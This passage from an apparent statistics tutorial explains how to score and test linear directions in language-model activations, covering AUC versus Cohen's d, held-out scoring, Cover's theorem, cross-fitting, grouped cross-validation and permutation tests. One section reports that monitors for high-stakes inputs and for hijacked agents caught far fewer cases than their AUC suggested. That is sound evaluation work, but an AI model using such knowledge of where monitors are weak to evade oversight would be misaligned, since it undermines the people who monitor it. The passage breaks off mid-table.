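Different scores often agree roughly. Across the 36 datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, d correlated significantly with AUC. But single concept pairs can still swap places. Suppose the researcher has four held-out examples per concept and gets these projections:

| Concept pair | Lower class | Higher class | AUC | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
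| Warnings and threats | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 7, 9, 11, 45 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Requests and commands | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 9, 11 | 0.94 | 1.94 |

Every threat is above every warning, so the AUC is 1.00. One command, at 5, is below the request at 6, so 15 of 16 comparisons are in the right order and the AUC is 0.94.

Cohen's d reverses the ranking because the threat at 45, though extreme in the correct direction, raises the pooled standard deviation. For requests and commands, the means are 3 and 8 and the standard deviation is 2.58 in both classes, so d = 5 / 2.58 = 1.94. For warnings and threats, the means are 3 and 18. The difference is three times as large, but the pooled standard deviation is 12.9, so d = 15 / 12.9 = 1.16. If that threat had projected to 13 instead of 45, d would be 2.71 and both scores would rank warnings and threats first.

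### Which score to use

AUC is a sensible default for ranking concept pairs if the researcher expects most pairs to overlap, since a few outliers can't reorder the list. If she expects many near-perfect separations, as with concepts that differ in vocabulary, d is better because it has no ceiling, though it's then worth checking the histograms for outliers. With either score, she needs to fit all the directions by the same method.

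AUC is usually the best choice for detecting whether there is any separation at all. Its chance value is 0.5 whatever the shape of the distributions, as long as the researcher scores examples that were not used to fit the direction. Mahalanobis distance is the riskiest choice for this purpose because its estimates can be large even when the true value is 0.

For deployment at a fixed false-alarm rate, the relevant score is the share of true cases caught at that rate. The AUC averages over all cut-offs, including many that nobody would use, so it can favour the monitor that catches fewer true cases at the chosen rate. Suppose two monitors both give warnings scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first gives threats scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so its AUC is 0.76 and it catches 26% of threats at a 5% false-alarm rate. The second gives threats the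 same mean but a standard deviation of 2. Its AUC is only 0.67, but it catches 37% of threats because the wider spread puts more of them above the cut-off.

A monitor can catch far fewer cases than its AUC suggests. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that used activations and visible features of the text to detect high-stakes inputs. Its AUC was 0.957, but it caught 64% of cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. If the scores for the two classes followed normal distributions of equal width, a monitor with that AUC would catch about 78%. Some of the shortfall may come from the threshold, which Gao set conservatively. A monitor for hijacked AI agents had an AUC of 0.922 and caught none of 38 cases at its threshold for 5% false alarms. In the same experiment, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms allowed 18.7% to 20.0%.

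Setting such a threshold also takes more data than estimating an AUC. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent negative examples, even with the threshold above all of them. The researcher's 50 held-out warnings are too few. She would also have to decide whether to count false alarms per check or per task. As Gao points out, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of safe tasks if it makes ten independent checks on each.

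The share of flags that are correct depends on how rare the true cases are, and the AUC does not reflect that rarity. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, gives approximate figures for a tool with an AUC of 0.70. About 70% of the tool's flags are correct if half the people assessed go on to be violent, but only about 10% are correct if 3% do.

Whatever the purpose, the researcher should fix the score, the method for fitting the direction and any rule for the cut-off before she sees results. Otherwise she can pick the score that favours the concept pair she likes. In the example with four projections per class, either pair could rank first, depending on the score. Reporting other scores is fine if she says which one she chose in advance. The choice of score can also affect which layer she selects. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Cohen's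 d and a trained probe's AUC peaked at different layers, so anyone who picked the score after seeing both curves would have picked the layer too.

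## Scoring on data the direction has not seen

A direction usually separates the examples used to fit it better than it separates new ones, so the researcher scored hers on held-out prompts. Scoring it on the fitting prompts would have inflated both the AUC and Cohen's d, and with 4,096 numbers per activation, the inflation could have been very large.

### How large the inflation is

Suppose the activations for threats and warnings come from the same distribution, with covariance matrix Σ. The mean activations of n threats and n warnings will still differ slightly in every dimension by chance. The difference of means, w, combines these chance differences into one direction, and the prompts used to compute w will look separated along it.

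To find the apparent d, one needs the gap between the projected class means and the spread within each class. The gap equals w·w, the squared length of w, because w is itself the difference between the means. Each mean has covariance Σ/n, so w has covariance 2Σ/n and its squared length averages 2 tr Σ / n, where tr Σ (the trace) is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. The variance of the projections within a class is wᵀΣw, which averages 2 tr Σ² / n. Dividing the gap by the square root of this variance gives

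d ≈ (2 tr Σ / n) / √(2 tr Σ² / n) = √(2p / n), with p = (tr Σ)² / tr Σ²

The quantity p is the effective dimension. If the activations vary equally in k dimensions and not at all in the others, p is k. If a single direction holds half of the total variance, p cannot exceed 4, however many dimensions there are. With 50 prompts per class and no true difference, the formula gives these values:

| Effective dimension p | Apparent d | Apparent AUC |
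|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 0.999 |
| 4,096 | 12.8 | 1.000 |

On held-out prompts, the expected d is 0 and the expected AUC is 0.5 in every row. The held-out prompts did not influence w, so their means differ along w only by sampling error.

Real activations rarely vary equally in all dimensions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* found that two directions held 31% and 20% of the variance in its centred data. If they held the same shares within each class, p would be at most about 7 and the apparent d about 0.5. But rescaling every coordinate to the same variance, a common step before fitting, can raise p again.

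Scores on the fitting data are also too high when the classes really differ. Suppose the activations vary in p = 50 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the true class means are D = 1.41 apart. With n = 50 prompts per class, the fitting data give a d of about √(D² + 2p/n) = 2.0, or an AUC of 0.92. On held-out prompts, the same direction gives a d of about D² / √(D² + 2p/n) = 1.0, or an AUC of 0.76, as in the running example.

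The best possible direction, which runs from one true mean to the other, would reach a d of 1.41. The fitted direction scores lower on held-out data because part of it is noise from the fitting prompts. With 500 fitting prompts per class, d would be about 1.48 on the fitting data and 1.35 on held-out data. A low held-out score may therefore mean only that the fitting set was small.

### Random labels can separate perfectly

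Logistic regression can inflate the score further, because it looks for whichever direction best separates the fitting data. A theorem from 1965 counts the labellings for which a perfect direction exists. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. It takes m points in N dimensions and assumes that they are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Exact duplicates would break this condition. The number of two-class labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate without error is

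C(m, N) = 2 × [B(m−1, 0) + B(m−1, 1) + … + B(m−1, N−1)]

where B(a, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from a, and is 0 if i is larger than a.

The proof adds one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points under some labelling can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point in either class, so the old labelling leads to two new ones. Otherwise it leads to one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(m, N−1) of the old labellings lead to two. This gives C(m+1, N) = C(m, N) + C(m, N−1), and repeating the step produces the formula.

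When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every term and C(m, N) is 2ᵐ, the number of possible labellings. The researcher's 100 fitting prompts are points in 4,096 dimensions, so some direction separates them perfectly for any choice of labels, including random ones. A perfect score on these prompts is therefore no evidence of a concept.

The proof also shows that a perfect fit is weak evidence that a direction will classify new prompts correctly. With 100 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, for any labelling and any new point, some boundary separates the labelled prompts perfectly and passes through the new point. So some directions that fit perfectly will classify a new prompt as a threat, and others will classify it as a warning.

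With enough data, a boundary can no longer separate most labellings. *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) gives the capacity of a boundary as twice its number of adjustable parameters. At that number of points, exactly half of all labellings are separable. For a boundary through the origin in 4,096 dimensions, the capacity is 8,192 examples. The separable fraction changes abruptly around the capacity. With 100 points, a boundary can separate about 2% of labellings in 40 dimensions, half in 50 and about 98% in 60.

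When a space has more dimensions than training examples, Cover's theorem makes the score on the fitting data uninformative, but a direction fitted to a real difference can still work on new data. The researcher's direction came from 100 prompts in 4,096 dimensions and reached an AUC of 0.76 on new prompts. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a page on pattern recognition, concludes that one should avoid such spaces because classifiers built there are not expected to generalise, which is too pessimistic for activations.

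### Cross-fitting

The plain ("plug-in") estimate of the Mahalanobis distance D between the class means is inflated in the same way. In the simulation by Hai and Li, it was 3.24 although the true distance was 0. The formula √(2p/n) gives nearly the same value, 3.2, for n = 150 examples per class and equal variance in all p = 768 dimensions.

The plain estimate of D², Δ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹Δ̂, tends to be too high because it uses Δ̂, the noisy estimate of the difference between the class means, twice. Δ̂ is the true difference plus noise, so the product includes the noise multiplied by itself. This term is always positive and grows with the number of dimensions.

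Cross-fitting estimates the two factors from different data. Hai and Li split the examples into halves A and B, then estimated the mean difference in each half and the covariance in A. They computed Δ̂_AᵀΣ̂_A⁻¹Δ̂_B and averaged the result over four random splits. The noise in A is independent of the noise in B, so their product averages to zero.

Any single estimate of D² can still be somewhat above or below the true value. In the simulation, the cross-fitted distance was 0.50, which corresponds to a D² of 0.25, compared with 10.5 for the plain estimate. In Hai and Li's tests with many dimensions relative to the number of examples, the median error was 8% of the true distance with cross-fitting and 75% without it.

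The same idea works for the AUC or Cohen's d. The researcher can fit a direction on half A of the prompts and score it on half B, then fit another on B and score it on A, and average the two scores. Every prompt is then used for both fitting and scoring, but no direction is scored on the prompts used to fit it.

### From a single split to nested cross-validation

A single split, as in the running example, is the simplest remedy. The researcher randomly assigns each prompt to the fitting or the scoring half before she computes anything. If she centres the activations, rescales them or reduces them to principal components, she must estimate the parameters of those steps from the fitting half alone and apply them unchanged to the scoring half. If she revises the direction after seeing the score, the scoring half is no longer held out.

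With a single split, the score belongs to one particular direction, which she can save and use later. The drawback is that she can use only half of her prompts to fit the direction and only the other half to score it.

Cross-validation uses every prompt for both fitting and scoring. With five folds, the researcher divides her 100 threats and 100 warnings into five parts, each with 20 threats and 20 warnings. She fits a direction on four parts, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until she has used each part once for scoring. She then averages the five AUCs. Computing each AUC within its fold is safer than pooling the projections, because the five directions can differ in scale and offset.

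The average score measures the fitting procedure rather than any one of the five directions. To get a single direction to keep, she refits on all 200 prompts, and the cross-validated score will usually underestimate that direction's performance slightly. In the example with 50 equal dimensions and a true distance of 1.41, directions fitted on 80 prompts per class would reach an AUC of about 0.78 on new data, and a direction fitted on all 100 would reach about 0.79. Repeating the process with reshuffled folds makes the average depend less on one division of the prompts, but adds no new prompts. The five directions are also fitted on mostly the same data, so a test that treats their scores as independent gives too many false positives.

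Ordinary cross-validation is not enough if the researcher also tunes a setting, such as the penalty strength in logistic regression. Suppose she tries ten strengths, computes a cross-validated AUC for each and reports the highest. Each direction was fitted without the data used to score it, but she used those scores to choose the strength, so the highest AUC is again too high. Choosing a layer this way has the same effect.

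Nested cross-validation adds an inner loop to choose the strength. The researcher sets aside one outer fold and runs a complete cross-validation on the other four for each of the ten strengths. She refits on all four folds with the strength that does best, then scores the result on the fold she set aside. She repeats this for each outer fold. With five outer and five inner folds, tuning takes 250 fits and the final directions take five more, which requires little compute for linear probes. The selected strength may differ between outer folds, which is acceptable because the score describes the whole procedure, including the tuning.

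### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists call this kind of mistake circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to characterise the variables for a test and then to run the test. In its example, neurons show no overall change in activity after a manipulation. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, and find that activity increased in the low group. But some neurons had low readings beforehand only by chance, and their next readings would tend to be higher even if the manipulation did nothing.

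The equivalent in interpretability may look like data cleaning. Suppose the researcher inspects the held-out projections and removes the ten lowest of the 50 threats because they seem atypical on rereading. The AUC rises from 0.76 to about 0.86, although neither the direction nor the model has changed. If she had removed atypical prompts before seeing any projections, the score would be valid for a narrower set of threats.

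Kriegeskorte and colleagues made the warning widely known in 2009, as a later study of memory, *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, acknowledges. According to the study, researchers who want to select brain regions for further analysis can use an independent dataset, or a criterion that doesn't favour the difference they want to test, such as high activity in both conditions. The study analysed the whole brain instead of selecting regions. The most active regions were almost absent from the networks it found, so restricting the analysis to them would have given very different results.

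The best-known dispute about circular analysis also began in 2009, with Vul, Harris and colleagues' *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. The paper questioned studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality measures. Measurement error limits how high such correlations should be. If repeated measurements correlate at 0.7 for the brain data and 0.8 for the questionnaire, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only about √(0.7 × 0.8) = 0.75.

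The suspect method was to search the brain for places where activity correlated strongly with the trait, then report the correlation at those places in the same data. According to the magazine The Psychologist, Vul and his colleagues contacted the researchers who ran 54 studies and found that 54% of the studies had used a seriously biased method.

Critics disputed the size and cause of the bias. Some neuroscientists replied that the inflation averaged only about 0.12, and that noise alone would rarely produce large correlations in samples of typical size. Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but attributed this to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. In a small sample, only a very large correlation can pass a strict threshold, so the published values are mostly overestimates. He argued that the inflation might be even worse than Vul and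 colleagues had suggested.

The problem is worse in interpretability research. A brain-imaging study of this kind picks from a finite list of locations, whereas fitting a direction adjusts 4,096 weights at once and can combine many weak chance differences into one strong apparent separation.

### When examples are not independent

A random split only works if the held-out examples are unrelated to the training examples. Many interpretability datasets contain groups of related examples, such as tokens from one response, sentences from one template or paraphrases of one prompt. If the split puts members of the same group on both sides, a probe can score well by recognising the group.

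An experiment with R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, shows how recognisable a group can be. A researcher had the model answer 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and recorded the layer 10 activation for every token of every response, which gave over 10,000 vectors. He then trained a logistic regression to identify which response each vector came from. Under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, it was right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The figure was so high that he worried about an error. A random forest, a different type of classifier, reached 65%, which he found easier to believe and which is still far above chance.

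Suppose someone uses these vectors to test whether the model represents that its answer will be wrong. All tokens of a response share one label, correct or incorrect. A classifier that identifies which response a token came from 90% of the time could look up that response's label and be right about 95% of the time, even if a coin flip had decided the labels. A linear probe can also fit arbitrary labels, though without a lookup. By Cover's theorem, one direction can divide the average vectors of 50 responses into any two groups if the space has at least 50 dimensions.

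The remedy is a grouped split, which puts each whole group in either the training set or the test set. The researcher lists what her examples share, gives every example a group label, and divides the groups into folds. If she tunes a setting, the inner folds need the same grouping. Grouping corrects only the score. The probe can still learn features of individual responses during fitting, and extra tokens from the same responses may even make the probe worse. Keeping one token per response is a crude alternative that is often enough.

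*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, tested probes that predict whether a model's answers about people are correct, comparing random splits with splits that kept all questions about the same person together. For one set of questions in Mistral, a small neural network scored 0.867 under the random split and a perturbation method scored 0.846. Under the grouped split, the neural network fell to 0.681 and the perturbation method only to 0.824. Choosing a method by its random-split score would therefore have led to the wrong choice. The random split had no exact duplicates, and the preprocessing used only the training data, so the usual precautions would not have caught the problem.

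An average can hide how much overlap between training and test data inflates individual scores. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes to recognise 35 categories of tokens in a model's vocabulary. Under a random split, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in the training set, such as a capitalised version. Keeping variants on the same side of the split, both for the final score and for tuning the penalty, lowered the median balanced accuracy only from 0.874 to 0.841. But one category fell to 0.500, which is chance, at every stage of training, so its accuracy above chance had come entirely from the variants.

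Leakage can also make a score too low. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of examples that were nearly identical except that only one contained a conflict. A random split often put one example of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The closest training example then had the opposite label, and accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. The leaky scores would have misled anyone who used them to choose a layer.

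How much grouping matters depends on the design. Hai and Li combined every sentence context with markers for both demographic groups, such as "man" and "woman", so a context did not reveal the label. Their AUC was at most 0.011 higher with random folds than with folds that kept each context's examples together. They still recommend grouped folds as the default for less controlled text, and suggest using the difference between the two scores as an easy check for leakage. A small difference is evidence only against leakage through the grouping tested. For instance, grouping examples by template won't reveal leakage through shared topics.

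Grouping can mean discarding examples that belong to more than one group. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) studies relations between pairs of words, such as "body" and "leg", and keeps each word and its variants on the same side of a split. It therefore has to discard every pair with one word in the training vocabulary and the other in the test vocabulary.

### How much a dependent sample is worth

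A grouped split removes the leakage, but related examples on the scoring side still carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Lazic (2010) calls the mistake of counting them as independent pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, he found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little information to be sure.

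To see how much information is lost, suppose a sample contains groups of m examples. Each example has variance σ², and any two examples from the same group have correlation ρ. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, obtains this pattern by treating each score as a part shared by the whole group plus independent noise. The variance of a group's sum then has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

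mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent examples would give a variance of mσ², so the dependence multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the number of independent examples that would estimate a mean equally well.

Suppose the researcher had written 50 threat templates and filled each in 20 ways, and the projections of sentences from the same template had a correlation of 0.5. The design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so her 1,000 sentences would count as about 95 independent ones. The standard error would be about 3.2 (√10.5) times as large as one calculated without accounting for the templates.

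Filling each template in more ways would hardly help, because 50 templates with this correlation can never count as more than 50 / 0.5 = 100 independent sentences. Spreading the same 1,000 sentences over 100 templates, ten per template, would raise the effective number from 95 to about 182.

The loss can also be large in evaluations of language models, where several questions often share a passage or a topic. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, accounting for this grouping made the standard error about 1.4, 1.6 or 2.1 times as large, depending on the size of the groups and how closely their questions were related. Mandujano Reyes also cites standard errors up to three times as large on real benchmarks. The design effect is the square of this ratio, so when the standard error triples, nine questions provide as much information as one independent question.

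The formula is exact for means of equally sized groups, and it is a rough guide for an AUC when each template produces sentences of only one class. In the running example, the AUC is 0.76, with a 95% margin of about 0.09 on either side. If the 50 held-out threats had come from five templates and the warnings from another five, a correlation of 0.5 would widen the margin to about 0.22, giving an interval from 0.54 to 0.98.

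If each template instead produces both a threat and a warning, whatever the two prompts share cancels when she compares them. Her estimate of the separation may then be more precise than it would be with independent prompts, so applying the design effect would overstate the uncertainty.

The researcher doesn't need to know ρ. She can resample whole templates, with all their sentences, and recompute the AUC each time to see how much it varies. She can also average the projections within each template and treat each average as one observation. This is simple and accounts for the dependence, but it increases the effect size because averages are less noisy than single sentences. With 20 sentences per template and a correlation of 0.5, a d of 1.0 between sentences becomes about 1.4 between template averages. The AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.84, which would overstate how well the direction separates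 individual sentences.

### Choosing the unit

The right group depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to, so the same 1,000 sentences can be a large sample for one claim and a small one for another.

| The separation would recur for | Independent unit | How to split or count |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences from the same templates | Sentence | Split sentences at random within each template |
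| New ways of wording the concept | Template | Keep all sentences from a template together |
| New people or topics | Person or topic | Keep all examples about each one together |
| New training runs of the same model | Training seed | Refit in each run and count one score per run |
| Other models | Model | Refit in each model and count one score per model |

In the running example, the prompts are independent, so each one counts as one unit when the claim is about new prompts. If the researcher had paraphrased each prompt five times, the original prompt and its paraphrases would together count as one unit.

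*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* looked for a direction that marks a switch from one category, such as farm animals, to another when a model lists animals. A probe that had only learned which animals tend to come before a switch would not show that such a direction exists, so no category appeared in both the training and the test data. At the best layer of Gemma-2-9B, the AUC was 0.72 just before a switch and 0.87 at the switch.

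The word "seed" can refer to different things. That study used different random seeds to generate 100 lists per model, but always from the same prompt, so the lists support a claim about new lists from that prompt. A claim about other tasks would need other prompts, and the paper leaves open whether its results extend to natural speech. A training seed sets the random choices in training, such as the initial weights, so each one produces a new network. A seed that only reshuffles examples into folds produces no new data.

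For claims about training runs or models, a researcher can't simply hold some out and project their activations onto a direction fitted in another network, because the coordinates of one network generally have no fixed relation to those of another. She has to fit and score a direction within each network, which gives one score per network regardless of the number of prompts. More prompts make each score more precise, but they add no information about how much networks differ.

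Even separate models may not be independent samples. Hai and Li tested six models, but four were different sizes of GPT-2. Because these four share an architecture and much of their training, agreement among them is weaker evidence about language models in general than agreement among four unrelated models would be.

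## Testing a single score against chance

Once the researcher knows which of her observations are independent, she can work out how often an AUC of 0.76 would occur if her labels were unrelated to the activations. The most direct way is a permutation test, which compares the observed score with scores from shuffled labels.

### The permutation test

For the direction that separates threats from warnings, the steps are:

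1. Fit the direction on the fitting half, project the 100 held-out prompts onto it and compute the AUC.
2. Shuffle the held-out labels, so that a random 50 of the projections count as threats and the other 50 as warnings, and recompute the AUC.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B shuffled scores.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the observed one, and call this number b.

The p-value is

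p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With B = 9,999 shuffles, almost certainly none of the shuffled AUCs would reach 0.76, so p would be 1/10,000, or 0.0001. The test takes a few seconds because it doesn't refit anything. The same steps work for Cohen's d or any other score.

The researcher counts only high scores because she has already used the fitting half to determine which way the direction points. If an AUC far below 0.5 would have interested her just as much, she should count every shuffled score at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one, on either side. This roughly doubles the p-value.

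### Why the formula adds 1

Computing the p-value as b / B, the share of shuffled scores that reach the observed one, produces too many false positives. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows this and reports that many genomics papers and software packages use b / B.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real labels are one more random labelling, so the observed score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of itself and the B shuffled scores. Each value of b from 0 to B therefore has probability 1/(B + 1). The chance of getting b or fewer is (b + 1)/(B + 1), which is the formula above.

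The share b / B is 0 when the observed score is higher than every shuffled score. Without a real effect, this happens in an average of one in B + 1 experiments. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, b / B passes when b is 0 or 1, so the false-positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, which hardly matters for a single test at that threshold. At stricter thresholds the error can be large. With 99 shuffles, b / B is 0 in 1% of experiments without a real effect, and a p-value of 0 passes any threshold, including 0.001.

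This mistake matters most when someone runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly 0, and no correction for the number of tests would remove them. In a search of 6,080 combinations of concept pair and layer, the same mistake would produce about six p-values of 0.

With the added 1, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), so a result of 0.0001 from 9,999 shuffles means "0.0001 or less". More shuffles lower this limit and make the p-value more stable. If the p-value from all possible shuffles is 0.05, an estimate from 999 random ones has a standard error of about 0.007, so one run might give 0.043 and the next 0.057. With 9,999 shuffles, the standard error is about 0.002.

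### Small samples

More shuffles don't help when there are few labellings to draw from. Perfect separation of three threats from three warnings has a p-value of 1/20, as in the earlier example, because only 20 labellings exist. About 500 of 9,999 random shuffles would reproduce the real labelling, so p would still be about 0.05. Four threats and four warnings allow 70 labellings, so perfect separation has a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014.

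In samples this small, it is easier to go through every labelling once. The p-value is then the share of labellings, including the real one, that score at least as high as the observed score. If the researcher draws random shuffles instead, the formula with the added 1 gives a p-value that is slightly too high, because the real labelling can turn up among the shuffles. Phipson and Smyth provide a correction, but two groups of 50 have about 10²⁹ possible labellings, so the correction makes no difference there.

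A small-sample test is often stricter than its nominal threshold because the possible p-values are so far apart. With four examples in each group, two of the 70 labellings give an AUC of 15/16 or more (p = 0.029), and four give 14/16 or more (p = 0.057). A test at the 0.05 level therefore requires an AUC of at least 15/16, and its actual false-positive rate is 2.9%.

### Shuffling with and without refitting

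The test above keeps the direction fixed and shuffles only the held-out labels. Its null hypothesis is that threats and warnings have the same distribution along this direction. The test suits a researcher who plans to use the direction, for instance in a monitor.

She can instead shuffle the labels of all her prompts, fit a new direction to the shuffled labels, and score it the same way as the real one. The null hypothesis is now that the labels are unrelated to the activations as a whole, and the test covers the entire procedure for finding and scoring a direction. It suits a claim such as "these activations contain linearly readable information about threats". For each shuffle, she must repeat every step that uses the labels, including the choice of a penalty strength or layer if she chose it by its score.

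For an AUC from a single held-out split, refitting barely changes the p-value. The shuffled held-out labels are unrelated to the direction whether or not it is refitted, so the shuffled AUCs have the same distribution either way. Refitting matters when the researcher fits and scores on the same prompts. In the earlier example with 50 equally varying dimensions, Cohen's d on the fitting data was about 2.0, and would have been about 1.4 with no real difference. If she refits after each shuffle, the shuffled values centre on 1.4 and the comparison is fair, although 2.0 is still an inflated estimate of the separation. If she keeps the direction fixed and shuffles only the labels, the shuffled values centre on 0, and even a d of 1.4 looks highly significant. With 4,096 equally varying dimensions, the refitted test would also fail for the AUC, because real and shuffled labels would both give 1.000.

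Standard software can run the refitted version. *Test with permutations the significance of a classification score*, a worked example from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, applies it to a cross-validated accuracy. The example shuffles the labels 1,000 times for measurements of three iris species, then does the same for 20 columns of random numbers with the same species labels. The p-value is very low for the real measurements and high for the random numbers. According to the example, a high p-value can also mean that the classifier was unable to use a structure that does exist. For instance, a difference of means would not separate threats from warnings if the threats lay evenly on both sides of the warnings.

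### What may be shuffled

A permutation test is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, every labelling the shuffle can produce was as likely as the real one, a condition called exchangeability. The researcher's prompts meet this condition because she wrote each one independently. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real division into two sets of 50 was no more likely than any other.

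Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, add a condition missing from Phipson and Smyth's proof. The permitted shuffles must form a mathematical group. This means that leaving the labels unchanged counts as a permitted shuffle, each permitted shuffle can be reversed by a permitted shuffle, and any two performed in succession are equivalent to a permitted shuffle. Shuffling freely meets this condition, as does shuffling only within each topic.

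A balanced shuffle gives each new class exactly 25 real threats and 25 real warnings, so the new labels are uncorrelated with the real ones. This makes a lucky score look rarer than it is. A full set of shuffles includes labellings that closely resemble the real one and therefore have similar scores, but balanced shuffles leave these out. Hemerik and Goeman cite earlier work that warns against balanced shuffles because they cause too many false positives.

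Related examples break exchangeability in a way that is easier to miss. In the earlier case, 50 held-out threats came from five templates and 50 warnings from five others, with a correlation of 0.5 within each template. All ten sentences from a template share a label, so a labelling that splits them up could never have occurred. Shuffling individual sentences almost always produces such a labelling. It also gives too narrow a range of scores, because chance differences between templates average out when their sentences are spread over both classes. Based on the design effect, the true standard deviation of the AUC under the null hypothesis is about 2.3 times the standard deviation across shuffles, and a test at 5% would give false positives about 24% of the time.

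Shuffling the labels of whole templates fixes this. There are 252 ways to label five of ten templates as threats, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.004. If each template instead produced one threat and one warning, the right shuffle would randomly swap or keep the two labels within each template. Five such templates have 2⁵ = 32 possible labellings, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.031. With four templates it is 0.063, so even a perfect result would not be significant at the 0.05 level.

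When labels change within a group, a shuffle has to move the group's whole series of labels together. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks to track a property of a sequence as they read it, such as how deeply nested the current bracket is. Each position has its own label, and neighbouring labels are closely related because the depth changes by one at each bracket. To check the probes, Jiang gave each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence and trained new probes on the result, with ten shuffles and three training seeds.

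For nesting depth, the probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 24% of the time, although there are 11 possible depths. Guessing from position alone does as well, because some depths are impossible at some positions. A sequence can't be deeply nested at its second bracket, for example. Jiang shuffled whole series of labels, which preserves this link between position and label. If Jiang had shuffled the labels of single positions, the baseline would have left out what position contributes. The real probes reached 100%, so the choice of shuffle hardly matters for this result, but a real accuracy of 26% would have looked quite different against the two baselines. Jiang uses the shuffles as a control and reports no p-value. Ten shuffles of one network's labels could not have given a p-value below 1/11 (0.09).

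Swapping whole series is simple here because the sequences have equal lengths. If the texts differ in length, a researcher can either swap only among texts of the same length or first reduce each text to one number.

### The null distribution of the AUC

For an AUC on held-out data, the researcher can do without shuffling, because the distribution of the shuffled scores is known. If there are no ties, it depends only on the number of examples in each class. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is

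σ₀² = (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂)

The formula follows from the definition of the AUC as the share of comparisons in which the threat is higher. There are n₁n₂ comparisons, each with a probability of ½ under the null hypothesis and so a variance of ¼. Two comparisons with no prompt in common are independent. Two that share a threat are not, since a threat that beats one warning probably has a high projection and will tend to beat the next. It beats both with probability ⅓, because each of the three prompts is equally likely to be the highest. The covariance is therefore ⅓ − ¼ = 1/12, and it is the same for two comparisons that share a warning. Each comparison shares its threat with n₂ − 1 others and its warning with n₁ − 1 others, so the variance of the average is

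[¼ + (n₂ − 1)/12 + (n₁ − 1)/12] / (n₁n₂) = (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂)

For 50 threats and 50 warnings, σ₀ is √(101/30,000) = 0.058. The distribution is close to normal at this sample size, so the highest 5% of scores under the null hypothesis lie above about 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058 = 0.595. The observed 0.76 is 4.5 standard deviations above 0.5, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 4 in a million.

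| Examples per class | Standard deviation under the null | Lowest AUC with one-sided p ≤ 0.05 | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.255 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.217 | 0.94 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.191 | 0.84 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.132 | 0.73 | 0.000005 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.595 | Negligible |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.548 | Negligible |

The size of the smaller class has the most influence on the threshold. With 10 threats and 90 warnings, σ₀ is 0.097 and the threshold is about 0.66, although the total is still 100 prompts.

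### Cross-validated scores

The formula is exact for a single held-out split, because the direction doesn't depend on the held-out labels. Researchers often apply it to cross-validated scores as well, and Hai and Li measured how inaccurate it can be there. In their preprint, they replaced the activations with random noise, so that there was no signal to detect, and ran the rest of their procedure unchanged. They fitted logistic regressions in grouped five-fold cross-validation, pooled the held-out projections from all five folds into one AUC, and repeated this with five seeds. They averaged the five AUCs and tested the average at a nominal 5% level.

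They did this for 11 combinations of sample size (100 to 1,000 examples), dimension (64 or 768) and the share of examples that were supposed to carry a signal. Most combinations had 1,000 runs, and the two with 768 dimensions had 400. They made a twelfth combination deliberately faulty by drawing 1,000 examples from a pool of 680, so some examples appeared more than once.

| Standard deviation used in the test | False positives in the 11 sound combinations | False positives with duplicated examples |
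|---|---|---|
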